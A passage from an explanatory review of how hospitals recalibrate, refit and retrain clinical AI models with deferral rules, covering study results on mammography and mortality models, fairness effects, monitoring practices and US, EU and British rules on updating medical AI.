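Recalibration replaces each patient's predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) with a + b × log-odds. Changing a raises or lowers all the risks, and changing b makes them more or less extreme. If a is 0.69 and b is 1, every patient's odds double. Estimating a alone takes relatively little data. When the outcome is rare, 100 patients who had it are enough to estimate the change in odds to within about 20%.

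In the studies Guo and colleagues reviewed, retraining a model often improved calibration no more than such simple corrections did. Guan and colleagues describe a later procedure that chooses the type of update based on how much performance has deteriorated. By its criteria, recalibration was enough in most cases, and full retraining was advisable only for major changes.

### Refitting the rule for new places and people

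Refitting the rule compares the model's answers with the clinicians' again, so unlike recalibration, it can account for a change in the clinicians. The most detailed tests of refitting come from CoDoC.

In the main test, Dvijotham and colleagues applied a mammography model to exams from an American community screening centre. They report that the model had not trained on this population and was clearly less accurate there. They refitted the rule on 8,783 local exams (139 with cancer) and tested it on 8,981 exams from other women (174 with cancer).

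| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single radiologist | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Model alone | 48.3% | 86.3% |
| Refitted rule, set to raise sensitivity | 56.9% | 87.5% |
| Refitted rule, set to raise specificity | 50.0% | 91.2% |

The rule raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over the radiologist (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2) or specificity by 3.2 points (2.6 to 3.7), with 55% fewer readings. The gain in sensitivity amounts to detecting 12 more of the 174 cancers, but the wide interval means the true gain could be close to zero. The gain in specificity is more certain and would lower the number of women recalled from 127 to 96 per 1,000.

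These numbers come from the 2022 preprint, which has some inconsistencies. Its results table lists them under the name of a dataset the model was trained on, although the text describes a new population. The text also gives 0.55 readings per exam, which would be a reduction of 45%, not 55%, unless the two figures refer to different settings. Google's page for the journal version (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, repeats the 55% but gives a 32% reduction in false positives for a large American dataset, whereas the specificities in the preprint imply 27%. The direction of the result is the same in both, but its exact size is uncertain.

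Both versions also report that a rule tuned on only 40 local cases did better than either the radiologist or the model, but the preprint's discussion gives no figures for this. In the local data, 1.6% of exams showed cancer, so 40 exams drawn at random would more often than not contain no cancers. CoDoC cannot estimate its score curves for cancers without examples of them, so a hospital trying to repeat this result would have to include cancers deliberately.

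In another test, the researchers applied the British rule to radiologists whose readings they had not used to develop it. Each radiologist improved in sensitivity, specificity or both. Sensitivity rose by an average of 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9 points, without any adjustment for individual readers. This suggests that a hospital need not refit its rule each time a radiologist joins, at least if the newcomer has similar training. The test does not show whether a rule would still work after a general decline in skill or a switch from senior radiologists to trainees.

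All these tests cover new places and people, not change over time. The rule for the American centre was fitted to data from women in the same population as those in the test, and the British test used a random sample of women screened at two centres between 2012 and 2015. Neither test fitted a rule in one year and applied it in a later one. The American gains are relative to the radiologist alone and the model alone, so they do not show how well the British rule would have done there unchanged, or how much refitting added.

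Radiologists had read every exam in the CoDoC tests, but a hospital that refits a rule already in use has clinician readings only for the cases the rule deferred, unless it has audited some of the cases the model kept. Without such an audit, the hospital can use its new records to narrow the range of model scores that lead to deferral, but it has little evidence for widening that range.

### Retraining the model

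If the model no longer ranks patients well, refitting the rule can limit the damage by deferring more cases, but only retraining can make the model itself accurate again. Retraining requires correctly labelled data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that when the definition of a disease changes, experts may have to relabel old cases, because nothing in the images indicates how the definition changed.

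The largest test of retraining policies among these studies comes from Toronto. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. Their model has no deferral rule and predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

The researchers used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distribution of the model's outputs in two groups of patients, so they could detect change without waiting for outcomes. They found a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. They detected no shift after a switch to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, or over the pandemic period as a whole. However, a 14-day rolling comparison revealed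 a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

Different hospitals benefited from different data. Training on all seven raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospitals. Adding more community data made the model steadily worse for academic hospitals. The researchers also tried transfer learning, in which a model trained on several hospitals is trained a little further at the one where it will run. At six of the seven hospitals, this worked best when the starting model came from hospitals of the same type. The seventh did best with a model that left out one other hospital.

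Subasri and colleagues simulated updates from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that updates triggered by a detected shift gave better results than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best version updated every 120 days, using data from the previous 60. Longer training made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients.

This comparison does not clearly show that the trigger caused the improvement. The best triggered version updated half as often as the slowest fixed schedule, so part of its advantage may come from less frequent updating. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using data from the same period in which they measured the gains. For the pandemic, the paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over a model that never changed. That is probably a misprint, because the unchanged model's AUC would then have been at most 0.56, and the paper's other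 gains are about 0.04 to 0.05.

Retraining can make a model forget older kinds of case that the deferral rule may still leave to it. Suppose a department retrains its model on images from a new scanner while an old scanner remains in use. The model may get worse on images from the old scanner, but a rule fitted before the retraining will leave them to the model as before. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* counters this by keeping a varied set of older images and training on them alongside the new ones. In its tests, the model remained accurate on every type of scanner it had learned from.

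### Effects on different groups of patients

An update can improve average accuracy while making a model worse for some patients. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied this in 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicts whether a patient will have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. They divided the data into six periods and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest period only, retraining on a random sample of all past data, and retraining on all past data.

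The table gives the average AUC and the percentage-point gap in sensitivity between boys and girls, between younger and older patients, and between households with more and less education or income.

| Policy | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
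| Sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Using data from all periods gave the best accuracy and mostly smaller gaps. Compared with no retraining, retraining on the latest period narrowed the average gaps by sex and education, left the gap by income unchanged and widened only the gap by age, by one point. These averages do not support Bilionis and colleagues' statement that retraining on the latest period consistently widened the gaps. With so few patients, differences of this size may be due to chance.

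Up to 7% of predictions for individual patients also flipped between one update and the next, and flips were more common among girls, older patients and those from poorer or less educated households. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions.

The study also included a simple form of deferral. When a patient's data were too far from anything in the training set, the system made no prediction and a clinician reviewed the case. Among children from lower-income households, 8.4% had more than a tenth of their weeks deferred, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households. More deferral could help the lower-income children if clinicians' judgments are more accurate than the model's predictions, or harm them if clinicians are slow to respond. Whether it helped or harmed them is unknown because the study did not measure the clinicians' accuracy.

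Results from larger datasets are also mixed. *Emerging algorithmic bias* covers 1.74 million operations on American veterans. The researchers used models trained on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days, and tracked how performance differed by race and sex from 2014 to 2023. The gaps changed over time both with and without updates. When gaps were changing, updating sometimes restored fairness and sometimes widened the gap. Updating affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps, so a hospital that checks only the average could approve an update that harms one group.

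Deferral can itself reduce such differences. In the British data, the mammography model had lower specificity than the radiologists for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's exams, although it had no information about age. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC could not do better than the radiologists in this group. A hospital should therefore check the combined results of the model and rule for each group, because a gap in the model's performance between groups may shrink or grow once the rule divides cases between the model and clinicians.

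*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* asks when a widening gap should lead a hospital to pause a tool. With a deferral rule, the hospital could instead send only the affected group's cases to clinicians. This would be worthwhile only if the clinicians are more accurate than the tool for that group and have time for the extra cases.

### A better model with an outdated rule

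Retraining can improve a model and still make the team less accurate. In the earlier example, group A makes up 70% of patients and group B 30%, and the clinician is right on 85% of patients in each. The original model is right on 90% of A and 75% of B, so the rule leaves A to the model and defers B to the clinician. Suppose retraining changes the model's accuracy to 84% on A and 92% on B.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Cases sent to the clinician |
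|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 85.5% | none |
| New model alone | 86.4% | none |
| Old model with the old rule | 88.5% | 30% |
| New model with the old rule | 84.3% | 30% |
| New model with a refitted rule | 87.1% | 70% |

The new model is more accurate than the old one, but the team's accuracy falls by 4.2 points because the old rule defers the cases on which the new model is strongest. Refitting the rule recovers 2.8 points but more than doubles the clinician's workload, so a hospital might prefer to let the new model decide every case, with 86.4% accuracy. Testing the two models on their own would have supported the update, although keeping the old model and its rule would have been better than any of the arrangements with the new model.

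A mismatch can arise even if the new model ranks patients exactly as the old one did. Suppose a rule defers scores between 0.2 and 0.6, and the vendor halves the odds behind every score to correct an overestimate of risk. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.18, so the model now clears patients whom the rule used to defer. The hospital must convert the thresholds in the same way, to 0.11 and 0.43.

Networks that learn diagnosis and deferral together, such as Mozannar and Sontag's, avoid part of this problem because retraining updates both. If developers retrain only the diagnosis outputs, the deferral output still reflects the old model. One-sided feedback also leaves these networks with too few clinicians' answers to train on.

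An updated model may also behave in ways clinicians do not expect, which can make the clinicians and model perform worse together, as Ötles and Denton (2023) point out in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*. They developed a measure of compatibility that compares how the old and new models rank patients, and a training method that encourages the rankings to agree. On intensive care records, the training method raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) over existing ways of choosing a model, without reducing the model's ability to distinguish patients by risk. The study did not involve a deferral rule or measure clinicians' decisions.

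Compatibility of this kind would also help an old rule, since a model that ranks patients much as before is more likely to be weak on the same cases. The new model and rule still need to be tested as a pair. Before an update, a hospital can run the new model on past cases that clinicians have read, refit the rule and compare the new pair with the old one.

### When to update

A hospital can update a deferral rule on a schedule, when monitoring detects a change, or continuously. Scheduled updates are the easiest to plan and test, and they suit slow changes. Guan and colleagues describe a Maryland study of in-hospital deaths in which models remained effective for more than a year, then gradually declined and needed retraining. Yearly updates would be little help after a scanner upgrade that triples the number of deferred cases in a week.

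Triggered updates can respond to such an upgrade, and the Toronto results favour them. But a trigger based on inputs or scores will miss a change in the clinicians or in the definition of a disease. Guan and colleagues also cite a comparison of 14 drift detectors on synthetic data, in which more precise detection did not always lead to better predictions.

Continuous updating has shown little advantage so far. In the studies Guo and colleagues reviewed, the most common form was Bayesian updating, which adjusts the model's parameters slightly as each batch of data arrives. It preserved calibration but did no better than simple recalibration. Online deferral rules have theoretical guarantees but have not been tested in clinics. Continuously aligning scores is a more modest step that worked in Roschewitz and colleagues' simulations as long as only the scanner changed.

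A hospital can also use its data to decide how extensive each update should be. One procedure in Guo and colleagues' review compares leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and retraining it, then selects the simplest option that performs about as well as the best. It selected more complex updates when calibration had deteriorated further or when more data were available. The same approach could cover a deferral rule if the hospital compared the accuracy of the whole team and added refitting to the options, but none of the studies in the review did this.

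The remedies also take different amounts of time. A clinic with 250 mammograms a week can collect enough scores for alignment in one week. If one exam in a hundred shows cancer, the clinic needs more than a year to see 139 cancers, the number CoDoC's developers used to refit their rule for the American centre, and longer to confirm the diagnoses. If its radiologists' accuracy changes within a few months, the clinic will have to use small audits to adjust how many cases it defers, long before it can refit the rule.

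## Interviews, reviews and regulations: who watches and who may update

Many hospitals have not made anyone responsible for audits and updates. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI: ten clinical informaticists (specialists in hospital data systems), five experts in law or ethics, three clinicians and three computer scientists. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and an hour and covered AI tools in general, not deferral rules.

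### What hospitals do about drift

Nearly all the interviewees knew that models deteriorate, but Owens and colleagues found no hospital with a structured, well-funded plan for maintaining them, even among large academic centres. A typical approach was to check a tool's performance some time after its introduction against the published results. One chief medical informatics officer said the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had started by asking for a check at least once a year. With yearly checks, if a deferral rule began wrongly clearing more cancers the day after a check, the hospital might not find out for a year.

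Some failures were discovered only by luck. A computer scientist described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The system was not an AI model, but a deferral rule that used its results would have been choosing between model and clinician based on false information during that time.

The interviewees disagreed about who should do the monitoring. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should do it and thought hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on. A legal expert worried that hospitals rely on physicians to catch every error, and compared this to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Under a deferral rule, physicians cannot catch errors in the cases the model does not defer to them.

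Clinicians who do notice errors may not recognise a pattern. One interviewee imagined several nurses, months apart, each seeing a tool fail for a patient from the same small group and assuming it was a one-off. Staff turnover makes this worse, because the engineers who know a model best often leave for better-paid jobs.

Owens and colleagues argue that the lack of monitoring is partly strategic, since a hospital may escape liability for harms it never knew about. The interviews they quote give clearer evidence of competitive pressure and staff shortages than of a wish to avoid liability. The sample is small, and every interviewee did some academic research, so the study cannot show what share of hospitals monitor their models. Community hospitals usually have fewer data scientists than academic centres and probably monitor less.

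One informaticist proposed following American laboratory regulation, which requires each certified hospital laboratory to have a named director responsible for checking tests locally, even those regulators have already approved. A director for a deferral rule would need the model's scores, the clinicians' readings and the upgrade dates of every scanner, and different departments usually hold these records.

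A case at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, described in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, shows the need for such local knowledge. The hospital used a model, which had no deferral rule, to identify patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In the model's first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have either. The number jumped to 136 in February 2021 because the hospital had decided to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was still 22. An automatic alarm could have detected the jump, but only someone who knew about the decision could have explained it quickly.

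Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, note that model maintenance has long depended on user complaints. They recommend that hospitals also choose stable models, monitor performance and track planned changes to software and clinical guidelines. Tracking planned changes would be the easiest protection against the effects of a scanner upgrade, because the hospital knows the date in advance.

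### What the reviews recommend

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 25 reviews of what should happen to clinical AI after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but seldom specified what to measure, how often, or what result should lead to action.

Khan and colleagues (2024) reviewed frameworks for introducing AI into hospitals. Of these frameworks, 84% covered planning, 60% evaluation, 52% integration into clinical work and only 24% improvement after deployment. A hospital whose framework doesn't cover improvement after deployment may still monitor its models, but it has to work out how on its own.

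Another review, by Andersen and colleagues, covered 39 sources on monitoring. Only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three addressed whether a model stays fair to different groups of patients, and one of those described clinical use. El Arab and colleagues also warn that reviews often cite the same influential papers. Agreement among 25 reviews is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent studies.

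The reviews describe more practical experience with silent trials, in which a model runs on current patients but nobody acts on its output. A review of 75 such trials found that performance often fell when models moved from stored data to live use. One example is the London test of Google's mammography model, whose thresholds were outdated.

Silent trials are especially useful for deferral rules because clinicians still read every case. The hospital can compare the model with its own clinicians on all cases, including those the rule would assign to the model. This full comparison is no longer possible once the rule goes live, so a hospital should store the clinicians' readings as a baseline. Many of the 75 trials, however, focused on technical measures, with little study of how clinicians work.

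### The rules in late 2026

In the United States, many medical devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and some later changes to a device need another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can get such changes authorised in advance. A manufacturer can include a plan in its application that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

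Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new application. The FDA labels the recommendations in its December 2024 edition of the guidance as nonbinding. The guidance is addressed to manufacturers and gives hospitals no authority to alter a device.

Article 72 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that sell them, to actively collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. Hospitals may supply some of the data. Because the duty concerns the AI system, a provider could track its model's sensitivity and still not learn that one hospital's radiologists have become less accurate, which alone can make a deferral rule wrong.

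In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main requirements for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

It is less clear when the monitoring duty begins for medical devices, but it probably cannot bind them before August 2028. The rule that classes a medical device as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections of the Act's Chapter III, as are the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* nevertheless gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The wording partly supports that date, because the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Until the duty applies, medical devices are still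 subject to the separate surveillance duties in European medical device law.

Systems already on the market before August 2028 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor with an older system may therefore be reluctant to update it, even when the update would make it safer.

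In Great Britain, stronger surveillance rules for manufacturers took effect in June 2025. Under the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, hospitals should watch continuously for model drift and help the developer, who is legally responsible for keeping the device safe. Clinicians and patients can also report problems through the Yellow Card scheme, according to the *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* (2025) from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices.

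In non-binding advice, an expert group hosted by the MHRA recommends judging how urgent a case of drift is by its speed, size, cause and impact (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*). A large, sudden drift in a diagnostic system might justify suspending the system and notifying the authorities, while a small, gradual one might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

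British law does not yet provide for change control plans. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 meeting where regulators, clinicians and companies discussed how such plans might work. The agency supports their use, but under current rules even a limited change to a device may require the device to be reassessed.

### Moving a threshold after a scanner upgrade

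Suppose a hospital uses a commercial mammography model with a deferral rule that clears exams scored below 0.27 and sends the rest to a radiologist. A software upgrade to the mammography machine raises the scores, as happened in Scotland, and the number of deferred exams triples. The hospital wants to raise the threshold to 0.43 to bring the workload back down.

If the threshold is a fixed part of the product, the vendor has to make any changes to it. Rotalinti and colleagues treat a new operating threshold as a change that the manufacturer makes on clinical advice and that has a large effect on performance and safety. Licences can forbid hospitals to recalibrate or retrain a proprietary model, according to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*. The hospital could change the threshold itself if the vendor supplied it as an adjustable setting, with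 instructions and limits that the regulator had accepted.

A hospital that built its own model has technical control over the threshold, but it also takes on the developer's responsibilities. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, with the provider's duties. This provision is among those postponed to 2028. A hospital using a vendor's model can send more exams to radiologists without waiting for the vendor, since it is only using the model less.

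In the United States, a vendor that had foreseen the problem could have put the new threshold in its change control plan. The table shows what the plan might contain. Its three parts come from the FDA guidance, and the details are hypothetical.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for this case |
|---|---|
| Planned change | A separate deferral threshold for each software version of the machine, between 0.20 and 0.50, with no change to the model |
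| Method | Match recent scores to earlier ones, test the new threshold on exams with known diagnoses, and restore the old one if the test fails |
| Expected effects | Missed cancers if the threshold is too high, extra readings if it is too low, and differences by age and breast density |

If the right threshold turned out to be 0.55, it would fall outside the plan and the vendor might need a new application. A very wide range would avoid this but would be hard to test in advance. The plan should also cover changes in the clinicians who read the cases, since these can make a threshold wrong.

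The test on known diagnoses is the hardest part for a single hospital, which may need most of a year to see 100 cancers. A vendor with twenty such hospitals on the same software version could collect them in about two weeks, though confirming the diagnoses would take longer. This is a good reason to give the vendor the main responsibility. But the vendor may not know when a hospital upgrades a machine made by another company, and it does not automatically receive the radiologists' readings. The contract therefore needs to require the hospital to announce upgrades and share readings, and the vendor to respond within a fixed time.

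In Britain, the vendor would have to decide whether the new threshold is a significant change. The MHRA's draft procedure starts with the device's intended purpose, then covers the change to the product and finally its impact. The purpose stays the same, but workshop participants thought a reduction in human oversight was more likely to count as significant. It is unclear whether raising the threshold is such a reduction, because it sends fewer exams to radiologists than on the day after the upgrade but about as many as on the day before.

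Workshop participants also raised the problem of small changes that add up. Suppose a rule keeps 60% of exams, and five updates each raise that share by one percentage point. Radiologists then read 35% of exams instead of 40%, or an eighth fewer, although no single update looked important. A limit on the total change since the original assessment would prevent this.

Many people at the workshop also felt that a change control plan should not include changes that nobody can adequately monitor. For a deferral threshold, adequate monitoring would have to include audits of the exams the model clears. If a vendor's customers did not do these audits, the vendor would have to seek a new assessment each time it changed the threshold.

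### Whether a rule may update itself

The FDA's framework can allow a rule that learns continuously, but the vendor must describe in advance the changes and how it will test them. A rule that proposes a new threshold each month, tests it on a fixed set of exams and adopts it only within stated limits could meet these conditions. Getting approval would be much harder for the online method of Dang and colleagues, which adjusts its weights after every patient and sometimes picks a diagnosis at random. The vendor could limit the size of the weights but could not test every rule they might produce.

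Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A deferral rule that refits itself only to the cases it defers creates that kind of risk, so its provider would probably need to audit cases the rule does not defer.

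Britain has no equivalent route yet. Participants at the MHRA workshop worried that continuous training could amount to a constant series of significant changes, each needing assessment. Davis and colleagues list policy, validation and user acceptance as obstacles to continuous learning.

A deferral rule can adapt to some changes without learning after deployment. The time-dependent rule of Mou and colleagues may defer an exam at nine in the morning and keep an identical one at noon, but its parameters stay the same after training. A regulator could test it like any other fixed device, with the time of day as one of its inputs, and only refitting would make it a different device.

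### Review that tapers off

Regulators can also set the amount of human review directly. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments from a short list, with a fixed review schedule. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact for the next 400, then check a weekly sample.

This schedule sets the amount of review by how many patients the system has treated, not by whether the physician or the AI is more likely to be right about a particular patient, so it is not a learned deferral rule. Within each stage, an easy case may get as much review as a difficult one.

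The early stages are good for finding faults that were present from the start. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits apply to the system and patients at the time of the reviews and are weak evidence about later ones. At 50 patients a week, the system would reach its 500th patient in ten weeks. That period would not cover a full year of patients and might not include a software update.

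A change after the 500th patient is harder to detect. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week and its rate of serious errors rises from 1% to 3%. If physicians reviewed every decision, they would find about 24 serious errors in four weeks instead of the expected 8. If they reviewed only ten decisions a week, they would have a 30% chance of finding no errors in those four weeks. Finding one would be weak evidence of a change, because even at the old rate there is a 33% chance of at least one error in 40 cases.

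The first stage is also a poor baseline for later ones, because a physician who approves a prescription in advance sees the AI's proposal and may be inclined to accept it. A reviewer looking back may judge it differently. The 400 decisions reviewed after the fact are more comparable with the weekly sample.

If a weekly sample is random, it still has an advantage over a rule that sends only uncertain cases to physicians, because it includes cases on which the system is confident and wrong. A hospital could use a learned rule to choose which patients need a clinician and a random sample to check the rest.

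The count could also return to zero after a new model version or a change to the list of treatments, so that physicians again approve the next 100 prescriptions. At 200 patients a week, that would mean half a week of full approval, followed by two weeks of full review. Resetting the count would not help with unannounced changes, such as a gradual shift in who uses the service. The weekly sample would have to detect those.
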